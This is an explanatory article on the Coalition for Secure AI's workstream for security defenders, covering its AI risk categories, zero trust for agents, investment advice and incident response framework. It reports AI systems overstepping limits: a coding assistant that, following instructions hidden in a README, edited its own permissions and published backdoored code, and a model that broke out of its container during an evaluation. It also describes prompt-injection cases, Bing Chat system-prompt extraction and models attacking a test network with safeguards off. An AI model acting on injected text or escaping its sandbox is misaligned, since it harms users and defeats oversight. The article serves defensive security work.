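# The Coalition for Secure AI's workstream on preparing defenders

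## What the workstream is, and how it sees AI changing attack and defense

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that publishes free guidance on securing AI systems. One of its four workstreams, "Preparing Defenders for a Changing Cybersecurity Landscape", writes for the security leaders, engineers, monitoring staff and incident responders who defend an organization against attack. Its main publications are a paper on where to invest (July 2025), a framework for handling AI security incidents (October 2025) and a paper on zero trust for AI systems, which CoSAI (2026) announced in September 2026. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for access, wherever it comes from.

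### Who writes the guidance

Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) announced the group in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* on 18 July 2024, naming thirteen founding members besides Google, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. OASIS Open, an international consortium for standards and open source software, hosts CoSAI as an Open Project. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), anyone may contribute after signing a license agreement, whether or not they belong to OASIS. On CoSAI's governing board, however, each sponsoring organization has one vote, and the technical steering committee, which oversees the workstreams, also has one.

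That committee launched three workstreams in October 2024, on the software supply chain, defenders and risk governance, according to OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024). A fourth followed in 2025 on agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text. Josiah Hagen of Trend Micro and Vinay Bansal of Cisco lead the defenders' workstream. CoSAI's review of its second year (2026) lists two special interest groups in that workstream, one on zero trust and one on telemetry, meaning the logs and measurements a system produces about its own activity.

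Under the governance rules of CoSAI (2024), a draft becomes an official paper in several steps. The leads first get the workstream's contributors to agree on it. The steering committee and the governing board then have five days to review the text, and a majority of the whole committee must vote for it. Finally, the board holds a three-to-five-day call for consensus. The rules don't require anyone to test the advice in a working organization first.

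The board approved the investment paper, CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), on 14 July 2025. It is labelled a "Non-Standards Track Work Product", which OASIS describes as "informative and explanatory in nature". A formal OASIS standard has to pass through further stages and ballots. The paper is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaching a standard. Trend Micro and Cisco both sell security products, which is relevant to the paper's claim that enterprises "urgently need AI security products".

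### The aim, and what falls outside it

CoSAI has made its wording of the workstream's aim much broader since the founding charter. In the charter, CoSAI (2024) asked for a "defender's framework" that would identify the investments needed "to counter the offensive cybersecurity capabilities of current and potential AI models". On its GitHub page, CoSAI now asks for a framework of the investments that organizations need to make to deal with the security effects of AI use by businesses, attackers and defenders. That includes a company's own chatbot as well as a criminal's hacking tool. In both versions, the framework should show organizations how to scale their investment in defense with major advances in the offensive abilities of AI models.

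The charter's scope includes theft of a model, extraction of confidential training data, prompt injection (text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from or looks up, so that the model behaves wrongly). It excludes bias, misinformation, hallucinations, hateful content, and the generation of malware or phishing messages. An appendix to the investment paper also excludes deepfakes, fairness and consumer privacy.

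The workstream is about AI-armed attackers, but it leaves out malware and phishing, which the charter lists as matters of content safety. This probably means that CoSAI leaves it to others to stop models from writing malware. Helping defenders cope with malware once somebody has it would still be within the workstream's aim.

### Three kinds of risk

In the investment paper CoSAI sorts the ways AI changes an organization's risk into three.

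- **AI as a target.** Attackers go after the AI system itself, through prompt injection, data extraction or poisoning. In 2023 researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its confidential system prompt, the standing instructions its developers had given it, by asking carefully worded questions.
- **AI as a tool of attackers.** Criminals and states use AI to make familiar attacks faster, more sophisticated and more numerous, beyond what human defenders "can match alone".
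- **AI inside business processes.** Companies let AI systems approve software, review expenses or manage infrastructure. An attacker who corrupts such a system gets more than leaked data: the system goes on making bad decisions at the speed of the business.

The categories don't fit every example exactly. In CoSAI's best-known example, Samsung engineers pasted proprietary source code into ChatGPT to get help with debugging. This fits the third category only loosely, because the engineers exposed the code through ordinary use and there was no attack.

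The journalist Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, while companies were testing the hacking skills of their models, AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got through to real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The people running those models were testers, and none of CoSAI's three categories was written with such a case in mind.

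CoSAI also gives the three unequal attention. It states a "deliberate focus on the security of AI systems", and nearly all of the paper's practical advice concerns AI as a target or AI inside the business. Attackers' use of AI, the only subject of the charter's original wording, gets a short entry in the list and little discussion after that.

### Instructions and data in the same text

The claim that AI needs its own security measures rests on a technical argument. A core principle of computer security is to keep code, which tells the machine what to do, apart from the data it works on. A well-built program never treats data as instructions. CoSAI argues that AI models "fundamentally violate this principle". A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has to read as text through the same channel, and it works out from that text what to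 do next.

Suppose a company sets up an assistant to summarize incoming email, and a stranger sends a message with a line telling the assistant to forward the ten latest invoices to an outside address. An ordinary mail program would just display that line. The assistant takes it in together with the developer's instruction to summarize, and may act on either. If the assistant is an agent with permission to send mail, it can forward the invoices even though the stranger never stole a password or exploited a bug in the code. This attack, called prompt injection, can also happen with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and answers from them, if an attacker can get text into one of the documents.

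Many of defenders' usual tools look for a malicious file or a suspicious network address, so they can miss an attack written as a sentence in plain English. Testing is also less reliable than it is for ordinary software, because an injection that fails in a test may work later. CoSAI points out that identical models can give different outputs depending on random seeds, the earlier conversation and the "temperature" setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words.

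"Fundamentally" is perhaps a bit strong, because ordinary software has also mixed instructions and data. Attackers have long typed database commands into web forms and had badly written sites execute them. Programmers can prevent this by marking exactly which part of a request is data, and the database will then never run that part as a command. But language models have no equally firm marker. Developers can train a model to follow their instructions over a stranger's, which makes successful injections rarer but does not rule them out. So a cautious designer assumes that some will succeed and limits what the model can do when one does. The workstream's zero trust paper starts from that assumption and keeps decisions about access outside the model.

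### AI as a defensive tool

CoSAI also wants defenders to use AI themselves, mainly because security teams collect far more telemetry than people can read. Models can search it for anomalies, including patterns spread over more time and data than anyone could work through by hand. The paper mentions automated threat hunting (searching for intruders who have set off no alarm) and real-time analysis of behavior.

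The same passage warns that every AI tool deployed for defense "also expands your attack surface", the sum of the points where an attacker can try to get in. A model that reads security logs could leak what is in them. Poisoned telemetry might fool an AI-based monitoring system into missing an intrusion. The mixing of instructions and data makes this worse, since outsiders write part of every log. For example, an attacker could enter an instruction to the model as the user name in a failed login.

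CoSAI recommends isolating these tools, restricting their access, watching them for manipulation, and starting with low-risk jobs. Its example is alert enrichment, where the model adds context to an alarm, such as who owns the affected machine and what else happened on it that day, and a human analyst checks the result. Organizations can then "gradually expand to autonomous operations" as their teams gain expertise.

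Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, has since given similar advice about where to start, but with less confidence about where it leads. Martin reports that in September 2026 Chismon recommended starting with tasks such as summarizing threat intelligence for analysts, and explained why defenders cannot simply copy what attackers do with AI. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success that defensive software often lacks. Defensive mistakes also affect live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender was trying to prevent. Chismon called safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem. If he is right, CoSAI's last step needs research as well as practice, and a team could become very good at checking enriched alerts without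 getting much closer to that step.

### The forecast of July 2025 and the evidence of 2026

The investment paper reports that industry professionals expected AI-enabled threats from malicious actors within one to two years, that is, between July 2026 and July 2027. CoSAI names no survey behind the estimate, and the same paper says elsewhere that attackers are already weaponizing AI. If the estimate refers to the first AI-enabled attacks, it was out of date when it was published, because the NCSC had judged in January 2024 that all types of attacker, state and non-state, skilled and less skilled, were "already using AI, to varying degrees". The estimate makes more sense as a guess at when AI would noticeably change what defenders face, and in that sense it has held up fairly well.

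For most of 2026, the signs of AI's effect on cybersecurity were more warnings and patches than attacks. On 22 June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a rare joint statement. Its members expected advanced models to raise cyber risk over the coming months and said AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in a month. But as late as 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

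Three weeks later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Both reports can be true if attackers used AI more often but the total number of break-ins did not grow much. The attackers combined cheap open models with agent software originally built for authorized mock attacks. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The activity was noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

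The best evidence of what the models can do is a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, described in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network, named Zero Energy, with many recommended defenses and no deliberately planted way in. It then had three models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, attack the network.

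| Model | Result | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 runs that finished | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no successes | – |

The fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. However, no security team was watching the network, so the results don't show whether a model could stay hidden from defenders looking for it. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some share of British company networks, and expected openly available models to reach comparable ability during 2027.

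Its advice in response was to take systems off the internet where possible and patch the rest within hours. This is ordinary security work that applies even to a company that uses no AI. CoSAI's paper focuses on AI systems, so an investment plan based only on that paper would omit much of this work.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which reports expert views without making formal findings, helps explain why attackers gain first. The experts consulted observe that AI can reduce the steps and time needed to find targets and flaws. Checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches are harder to speed up, and an attacker needs only one opening. The experts also found no widely accepted way to measure AI's offensive abilities or track their growth. This is a problem for the workstream, which set out to scale investment to those abilities.

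According to the consultation, defenders may gain an advantage over the longer term, and some evidence already supports this. The British government's Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, used AI to search live government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The government has put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. In its annual review the NCSC argues that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", as Martin reports, because they own the environment, can install sensors in it and can decide what counts as normal behavior. The agency adds that the advantage "is not a given" and will require clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

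## Where the workstream tells security teams to invest

CoSAI based its investment advice on a review of existing guidance for companies. In a February 2025 draft, it assessed what each of the main security frameworks offered defenders of AI systems and what each lacked. The July 2025 investment paper contains shorter assessments of the frameworks, a set of practical steps and four areas where CoSAI wants companies to invest.

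### What the existing frameworks lack

The table gives the verdicts of CoSAI on six frameworks as of July 2025.

| Framework | What it is | Useful for | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The US standards agency's guide to managing AI risk | Identifying and governing risks | Practical ways to reduce them |
| CISA Zero Trust Maturity Model | The US cybersecurity agency's staged plan for adopting zero trust | Controlling who can reach an AI system | Any advice on AI itself, such as limits on a model's behavior |
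| MITRE ATLAS | A nonprofit's catalog of more than 80 techniques for attacking AI | Understanding attacks | Matching defenses |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs | A software security nonprofit's list of the main risks in language model applications | Advice that teams can apply at once | Other kinds of AI, and a link to company-wide risk management |
| AWS Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix | Amazon's guide to who is responsible for securing what | Dividing the work between customer and supplier | Detailed technical steps |
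| MIT AI Risk Repository | A university database of over 1,000 AI risks | Discovering risks | Ways to reduce them |

CoSAI says this is because these frameworks grew out of security for ordinary software. NIST's cycle of mapping, measuring, managing and governing risk, for example, is built around occasional software releases, but a company may update a model continuously. Some weaknesses of an AI system also appear only when people interact with it, so inspecting the code won't reveal them. The frameworks are also written for very different readers. Board members read that the company should "establish AI governance" and engineers read that they should "implement gradient masking" (a technical defense against misleading inputs), but security teams have to improvise most of the steps in between.

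Other organizations have since worked on the gap in CISA's model, which divides security into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. Microsoft has added an AI pillar to its zero trust workshop and released a reference architecture (a design for others to adapt) for using zero trust with AI. Companies can therefore get this guidance from a vendor, but CISA itself does not seem to have filled the gap. Netskope's *Part 2 Evolution of Trust*, a post on a security vendor's forum, proposes adding a sixth pillar for AI to version 2.0 of the agency's model. In November, Trent (2026) wrote in *The New Pillars of Zero Trust* that the classic pillars do not fully cover the risks from AI agents.

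CoSAI also concluded that the field needs "framework convergence, not proliferation", but it then published several frameworks of its own. By July 2026, these included one for incident response, one for dividing responsibility between companies, and a Risk Map with its own classification of AI risks (CoSAI, 2026). Each covers something CoSAI had found missing, but security teams now have more documents to reconcile than in 2025. However, CoSAI has brought OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance, another publisher of security guidance, onto its technical steering committee, which might help the three organizations agree on common terms.

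### Practical steps for a bank

One of CoSAI's examples is a bank that uses a language model. Besides protecting the model's interface, the bank has to check the model's output, classify its own data by sensitivity and keep a record of how decisions were reached. Suppose this bank has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts and drafts recommendations on small loans for staff.

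A traditional risk assessment looks for known software flaws and wrong settings. CoSAI also wants the bank to find out where the model came from, what data its developers used to adjust it, and whether its behavior drifts over time. Public internet data, for instance, may contain malicious examples. The bank should ask its supplier how it handles new versions, what it does when a model produces harmful output, and whether it can provide a model card describing the model's limitations.

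For supply chain security, CoSAI recommends established schemes for securing ordinary software and asks companies to extend their purchasing controls to models and agent software. The two chairs of its steering committee have since explained in *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* that models need such checks because pickle, a common file format, can run code as soon as someone loads the model (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026). In 2025 attackers placed two such models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They had deliberately corrupted the files, so the site's scanner gave errors instead of a warning, and the code inside opened a connection back to the attackers.

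Other attackers re-registered deleted account names and uploaded malicious models under the original models' names. The bank should therefore identify a model by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, rather than its name. It can also check the publisher's digital signature, although a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model. In April 2026, however, only NVIDIA's model catalog and IBM's Granite models came with signatures in the format that CoSAI had published.

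The governance step begins with who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision, which many organizations find hard to answer. CoSAI advises companies to decide how much risk they will accept, set up an approval process that allows for a model's uncertainty, and make someone accountable. The bank could put one executive in charge of the loan recommendations and not use the model for loans above a certain size.

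This doesn't settle disputes with outside suppliers. In a typical dispute CoSAI describes, the model provider blames the customer's configuration, the cloud company also blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. CoSAI's AI Shared Responsibility Framework of May 2026 is meant to settle such questions in advance. Work on it began in the workstream on preparing defenders and then moved to the one on risk governance.

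CoSAI divides the people who have to do all this into five groups:

- **Leaders**: the head of security working with the head of AI, so that security is part of a project from the start.
- **Implementers**: the architects and developers who build the assistant and its controls.
- **Operations staff**: the people who run the assistant and watch it for attacks.
- **Compliance staff**: those who keep version histories and audit trails, and who continue checking after launch because a model's behavior can drift without any change to the code.
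- **Red teams**: testers who attack the assistant themselves, for example by trying to make it reveal its training data.

On compliance, CoSAI observes that proving a decision was fair is very different from proving that a system logged access correctly, but it puts fairness outside its scope. A bank that uses a model in lending needs other guidance on how to prove its decisions are fair.

The investment paper also promises to help defenders understand which frameworks apply to their role, but it doesn't match any frameworks to its five groups. The February draft is more useful here because it matches eleven roles to frameworks. For example, an executive would start with NIST's guide and CISA's model, and an analyst monitoring for attacks would start with ATLAS and the OWASP list.

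### From six priorities to four

The draft named six changes that defenders needed to make. The investment paper has four investment areas, and the match between them is loose.

| Priority in February 2025 | Closest match in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Threat intelligence and attack detection | Divided between monitoring and threat modeling |
| Zero trust | An investment area |
| Model and data supply chain | A practical step, with detailed work left to another workstream |
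| Incident response | An investment area, combined with monitoring |
| Protection of models while they run | No area of its own |
| Training and red teaming | Red teams are one of the five groups of roles |

The new item, an inventory of AI assets, is sensible because a bank can't protect or test a model it doesn't know it has.

The draft was more specific than the investment paper about what to buy or build. It listed solutions under each priority, such as a bill of materials for every model (a list of its components and their origins), filters for hostile inputs, and a procedure for restoring an earlier version of a poisoned model. In the investment paper, CoSAI describes a problem under each area and explains why it matters. The entry on incident response includes the question "How do you contain a poisoned model?" but no answer. A security chief could use these entries to persuade a board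 that money is needed, but would have to look elsewhere for what to spend it on.

### Inventory, monitoring and threat modeling

CoSAI says most organizations have limited knowledge of their own AI systems, because departments adopt models without telling anyone. The bank's inventory would include the customer assistant, the exact version of its model and the documents it searches. It would also have to include the marketing department's chatbot and the coding tools the bank's developers use.

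Srinivasan and Rao tell companies to list every token, or stored digital key, that their AI tools hold, and to find out which employees run personal agents on work laptops. They describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that connected the chatbot company Drift to its customers' records in Salesforce, a sales database. Over ten days the attackers searched the records of more than 700 organizations, including the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. They used no malware, and every request looked like Drift's normal activity. A bank among those customers could have listed all its own models correctly and still have missed the token. The advice appears in a blog post, and CoSAI's list of publications from July 2026 has no paper devoted to inventories.

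Monitoring is difficult because security software has no baseline for normal use of a model. The usual detection rules miss prompt injection and model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries to copy what a model can do. The bank would need to record prompts, response times and patterns of use, and learn what is normal for its assistant.

Agents make monitoring harder because opening thousands of files in a few seconds may be normal for an agent but alarming for an employee. In a strategic update, CoSAI (2025) called for systems that can determine whether an agent's actions fit its assigned task and respond in seconds. The workstream published its incident framework in October 2025, but monitoring, the other half of this investment area, is less advanced. Srinivasan and Rao wrote in April 2026 that no standard procedures existed for monitoring agents' behavior.

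Threat modeling means working out in advance how someone might attack a system and what would stop them. CoSAI says that using ordinary software methods on AI is like using "a road map to navigate the ocean". Its main contribution since then is the governance workstream's Risk Map, which divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application layers, each with its own assets, risks and controls.

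The bank could use the map to follow one attack across several teams' work. For example, a loan applicant uploads a payslip containing hidden instructions (data), the model reads them as it drafts a recommendation (model), and the loan software shows the result to an employee as the bank's own analysis (application). If each team checked only its own layer, all three might assume another team had dealt with the payslip.

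CoSAI's January 2026 paper on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, covers one part of this in more detail, sorting nearly forty threats into twelve categories. The investment paper also called for maturity models, which grade an organization's practices in stages so that it can show progress. In October 2026 CoSAI introduced one for the AI supply chain, which helps the bank grade how it obtains models but not how it defends them afterwards.

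### Zero trust: keeping permission outside the model

Zero trust depends on knowing who is making a request, and usually on knowing how that person or program normally behaves. CoSAI argues that AI systems undermine both. Companies have long had two kinds of account: user accounts for people, who gain access gradually as their jobs require, and service accounts for programs that do a fixed task. CoSAI points out in its strategic update that an agent fits neither, because it can work alone for days, keep notes between sessions, start other agents to share the work, and run on equipment that the company doesn't control.

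CoSAI introduced the zero trust paper in September 2026 as a guide to handling "the newest category of insider threat: the AI system itself". The announcement's title gives the central rule, that authorization (deciding whether a request may go ahead) "can't live inside the model". If a bank leaves that decision to its assistant, with a standing instruction to show customers only their own accounts, text planted by an attacker may override the instruction.

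Srinivasan and Rao describe a flaw in Kilo Code, an AI coding assistant, that let an attacker hide instructions in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project to its users. The assistant read the instructions and, without asking the user, edited its own configuration to allow commands the user had blocked, then published code with a hidden way in for the attacker. CoSAI's workstream on agents has since adopted the principle that nobody should be able to change an agent's permissions through natural language.

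Several controls in CoSAI's other publications fit this rule. The investment paper recommends a separate login for each model interface, privilege levels for agents, and permissions based on how sensitive the data is and what a decision could lead to. The strategic update adds access that an agent receives only when a task needs it and loses afterwards. Srinivasan and Rao describe short-lived tokens and a gateway that every agent action must pass through.

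These controls would work together if, for example, a customer asked the bank's assistant why a card payment failed, and a dishonest merchant had hidden an instruction in the payment's description to fetch another customer's account.

1. The customer logs in. The bank's identity system gives the assistant a token that lasts a few minutes and covers only this customer's card payments.
2. The model asks for the payments. The gateway, which is ordinary software outside the model, checks the token and lets the request through.
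3. The model reads the merchant's hidden instruction, follows it, and asks for the other customer's account.
4. The gateway refuses, because the token doesn't cover that account, and records the attempt for the monitoring staff.

The injection succeeded in step 3, but the other customer's data stayed private. The gateway can't prevent every kind of harm, however. The hidden text could also make the assistant give the customer a false explanation or a fraudulent phone number, which requires no data beyond what the token allows. Ian Molloy of IBM, who co-leads CoSAI's workstream on agents, says in CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) that "credentials can be correct while outcomes are still harmful".

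Narrow permissions are also easier to set for this assistant than for one that helps a loan officer, who has good reason to open hundreds of customers' files. Srinivasan and Rao note that agents often inherit all the access of the person who started them. Reducing that access makes the agent safer but less useful, and someone at the bank has to decide how much to remove.

Monitoring can catch some of the misuse that narrow permissions allow. But in the February 2025 draft, CoSAI warned that attackers could use AI to imitate the traffic of legitimate users and systems, which would make zero trust less effective. The investment paper omits this warning. Such imitation mostly affects controls that look for unusual behavior. A token that covers only one customer's payments still gives an attacker no access to other accounts, however normal the request looks.

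Work outside CoSAI suggests that the paper met a real need. An independent preprint with the same main title, *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), reported in February that nobody had yet combined existing controls into a comprehensive framework for AI. The preprint proposes such a framework, which may have biased this finding, but CoSAI had reached much the same view seven months earlier.

### No prices, ranking or rule for spending more

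Under its founding charter, the workstream was to identify the investments defenders need and scale them as AI models get better at attacking. The investment paper identifies four areas but gives no costs, even as rough ranges, and doesn't say which area should come first. The workstream's leads nevertheless described it as "prioritizing critical investments" in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025). In a companion post, CoSAI (2025) told organizations to invest in all four areas immediately, which doesn't help a bank that can fund only one this year.

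The closest thing to a ranking is the timetable that Srinivasan and Rao published in April 2026. In the first week, a company should check what its AI coding tools have done, identify models by hash and list its tokens. Within the quarter it should start verifying model signatures and reviewing agents' access, and within the year isolate its coding agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the agents can reach. The order seems to follow how long each job takes rather than how much risk it removes. A CoSAI post from August 2026 argues that sandboxing "can't wait" and opens with an Anthropic model that broke out of its container during an evaluation.

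That post shows CoSAI adding urgency after a model did something new, but it doesn't give companies a rule they could plan around. In the strategic update of September 2025, a group of board members who were not speaking for all of CoSAI predicted that within 18 months a teenager with $100 of AI credits could carry out the most sophisticated attack a reader could imagine. The forecast looks less far-fetched since the AI Security Institute's test, although no security team was watching the network in that test. The board members also listed seven priorities for CoSAI, from agent identity to software development, but did not say how much more a company should spend if the forecast came true.

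The kind of rule called for in the charter would link a measurable event to a particular expense. The bank might decide, for example, that once openly available models can pass a test like the institute's, it will pay for staff to watch its network around the clock and install urgent patches within hours. The NCSC expects such models during 2027, so the bank could already put the money in next year's budget. CoSAI has mentioned no such rule in its announcements since the investment paper. These rules are harder to write because there is no agreed measure of AI's offensive abilities, but a company could start with a single public test and revise its rule when better tests appear.

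## How the workstream says to handle an AI security incident

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) describes in detail the incident response that the earlier investment paper covered only briefly. Its cover is dated 27 October 2025, though a page inside misprints the year of approval as 2026. In OASIS's press release of 18 November, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), the workstream's leads said they wanted to help organizations "move from theory to practice".

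After an ordinary break-in, responders isolate the infected machine, read its logs, fix the flaw that let the attacker in and restore the system from a backup. In a post introducing the framework, CoSAI (2025) asks what happens when the attacker simply asks a chatbot the right questions instead of breaking in. Suppose someone talks a bank's assistant into revealing another customer's balance. The login was valid and the servers worked normally, so there may be no infected machine to isolate. The main evidence is the conversation, and if the bank didn't save it, asking the same question again may not reproduce the answer, because the model can respond differently each time. There may also be no patch to install. The bank can rewrite the assistant's instructions or narrow its access, but it then has to monitor the assistant for a while before it can say the problem is gone.

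### What counts as an AI incident

CoSAI sorts AI security incidents into five domains.

| Domain | Incidents | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoning, leaks, tampering with inputs | Fake reviews make a model favor certain products |
| Model | Theft, extraction of training data, backdoors, misleading inputs | A secret phrase makes a model classify harmful content as safe |
| Deployment | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful output from harmless prompts, agents acting unexpectedly | An agent closes a curtain when the user says "thanks" |
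| Infrastructure | Unauthorized access, abuse of a service, attacks on software libraries | An attacker floods a translation service with requests |
| User interaction | AI-written malware and phishing, manipulated output, misuse of hallucinations, cultural bias | Criminals use AI to write flawless phishing emails |

The executive summary classifies incidents differently, into four groups: performance failures, security vulnerabilities, ethics and bias, and misuse. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but it includes algorithmic bias and deepfakes, which a note at the end of the same document excludes from CoSAI's scope. That note would also exclude four of the five kinds of incident in the framework's user interaction domain.

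CoSAI's reading guide sends security chiefs to the executive summary and incident responders to the five domains. The two groups may therefore use different names for the same event, which could cause confusion during an incident. The domains also define data poisoning as contamination of training data, although three of the framework's six sample playbooks deal with poisoned memories or poisoned lookup data.

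NIST is considering a simpler division. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). CoSAI could adopt the same division, which would move most of the user interaction domain out of its framework.

### From preparation to review

CoSAI matches its advice to NIST's general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guide replaced a 2012 edition and organizes incident response around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. CoSAI praises the guide for dropping the old linear sequence, but CoSAI's own workflow still goes through the stages in order. That is probably sensible, since a team in the middle of an incident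 needs to know what to do next.

| Stage | NIST function | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Decide who may put a new model into service; list models, datasets and prompts; filter inputs and outputs |
| Detection and analysis | Detect | Watch prompts, outputs and tool use |
| Containment and eradication | Respond | Switch to a safe earlier version, limit traffic, cancel leaked keys |
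| Recovery | Recover | Restore or retrain from a trusted version and test it before full service |
| Review | Improvement (part of Identify) | Use the incident in later training; update playbooks |

To prepare, the bank adds AI engineers and data scientists to its response team, stores secure backups of its models and practices restoring them. CoSAI recommends that staff talk through an imagined attack every quarter. It also suggests watermarking to deter prompt injection, which is puzzling because a watermark helps people recognize text that a model wrote but doesn't stop the model from following malicious instructions in text it reads.

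During detection and analysis, software flags suspicious conversations, unusual use of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and complaints from users, while people review a sample of high-risk activity. The responders then confirm that the event is a security incident, classify it, and work out which components, users and data it affects. CoSAI tells companies to set clear thresholds for alerts but doesn't suggest any. It also warns that a language model used as a monitor needs strong protection of its own.

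**Containment.** CoSAI gives short-term measures for each type of system:

- For a basic chatbot, check inputs more strictly, filter content and lower the temperature setting.
- For a chatbot with memory, isolate the session and reset the memory.
- For a RAG system, quarantine the suspect data source and check what the system retrieves.
- For an agent, disable its tools and tighten its permissions.
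- For an agent that uses RAG, combine these measures.

Disabling an agent's tools is the most dependable of these, because the agent then can't carry out an injected instruction even if it still tries to. Lowering the temperature makes answers more predictable, but it won't stop a model that already follows the attacker's instructions reliably.

**Eradication and recovery.** The team removes the poisoned data or rolls the model back to a safe version, then tries to reproduce the attack. Because the system's answers vary, one failed attempt is weak evidence that the fix worked, so the bank would have to repeat the test many times. CoSAI doesn't specify how many. The assistant returns to service in phases, with closer monitoring than usual.

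CoSAI wants a review meeting within one to two weeks to decide whether the cause was a design flaw, a badly built control, an operational mistake or a new technique. It also encourages companies to report what they learn to MITRE ATLAS, but its own references to that catalog are unreliable. The code AT1040 stands for extracting training data in one table and for evading safety filters in another, so a company that copied the codes into its reports could mislead their readers.

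The company may also have to notify regulators. CoSAI lists American and European laws on critical infrastructure, finance, health and personal data, and advises companies to consult lawyers about the deadlines. The list omits the EU's AI Act. As an article from the Cloud Security Alliance points out, Article 73 of that act introduces a duty for providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

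### What evidence to keep

CoSAI names ten kinds of telemetry and twelve fields to record. The fields cover:

- the time, the user or machine, and a number that links events in the same session;
- the prompt, the response and any documents the system retrieved;
- the tools an agent used;
- the model's name and version;
- possible signs of trouble: token use, response time, the model's confidence and any drift in its inputs or outputs.

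For the leaked balance, the session number would link the conversation to the database query that fetched the figure. The list of retrieved documents might show that the assistant had read a planted instruction, and the version number would show whether the supplier had just updated the model.

None of the twelve fields records changes to an agent's memory or to the documents and labels that a RAG system searches. The bank would need to log those changes, because the playbooks for memory and RAG attacks depend on spotting them.

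CoSAI advises responders to keep the model's raw output for the investigation, along with the user's prompt, the system prompt and all the settings. They also need logs from the web servers, databases and other tools connected to the model. They should copy the model's weights and the RAG system's database before containing the attack, since resetting a memory or deleting a document can destroy evidence. If the company trains models on users' conversations, it should be able to tell whether the attacker's text got into the training data.

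AI tools can help investigators read all this, and CoSAI repeats its advice to isolate them.

Prompts can contain customers' private details, and storing every prompt is expensive. CoSAI asks for privacy controls and wants companies to decide during system design how long to keep data, but it recommends no minimum period. The retention period matters for attacks that poison a memory or database, because the false record may sit there for months before it affects an answer. If the bank deleted its logs after 30 days, it might find the record but be unable to learn who planted it.

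### Who does what, and who can switch the model off

CoSAI divides duties between AI providers and their customers. Providers make the underlying model robust, train it to behave safely, secure the servers it runs on and build in standard safeguards. Customers control prompts and context, filter what passes through their own applications, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

So the customer has to detect attacks on a model that it usually cannot inspect. CoSAI says contracts must define each side's role in an incident, but it doesn't specify which logs a provider should hand over or how quickly. A bank that rents its model would be wise to agree on both with the provider before signing.

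A sample table assigns each task inside the company. The incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, and an AI engineer carries it out. Legal and compliance staff give advice, and the communications team is kept informed. The table omits the executive who runs the service, such as the bank's head of lending, and the security analyst who is likely to see the alarm first. CoSAI invites companies to adapt the table, and the bank might let the engineer on duty disconnect the assistant at night without waiting for a lawyer. If the model belongs to a supplier, the bank can only disconnect the assistant, because only the supplier can take the model offline.

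### Playbooks that machines can read

A playbook is a written procedure for one kind of incident. CoSAI wrote its samples in CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format that lets organizations exchange playbooks as structured files. Each file lists the steps and their order. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (2023) requires each action step to contain at least one command and name the person or system that executes it. Other steps branch on a condition, repeat a task or run several tasks at once. Software can carry out the automatic steps and pass the manual ones to staff. A digital signature lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the file.

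The six samples cover poisoned training data, prompt injection through several channels, false records in an agent's memory, altered tags in a RAG system, stolen cloud credentials, and hidden triggers in an agent's memory or lookup data.

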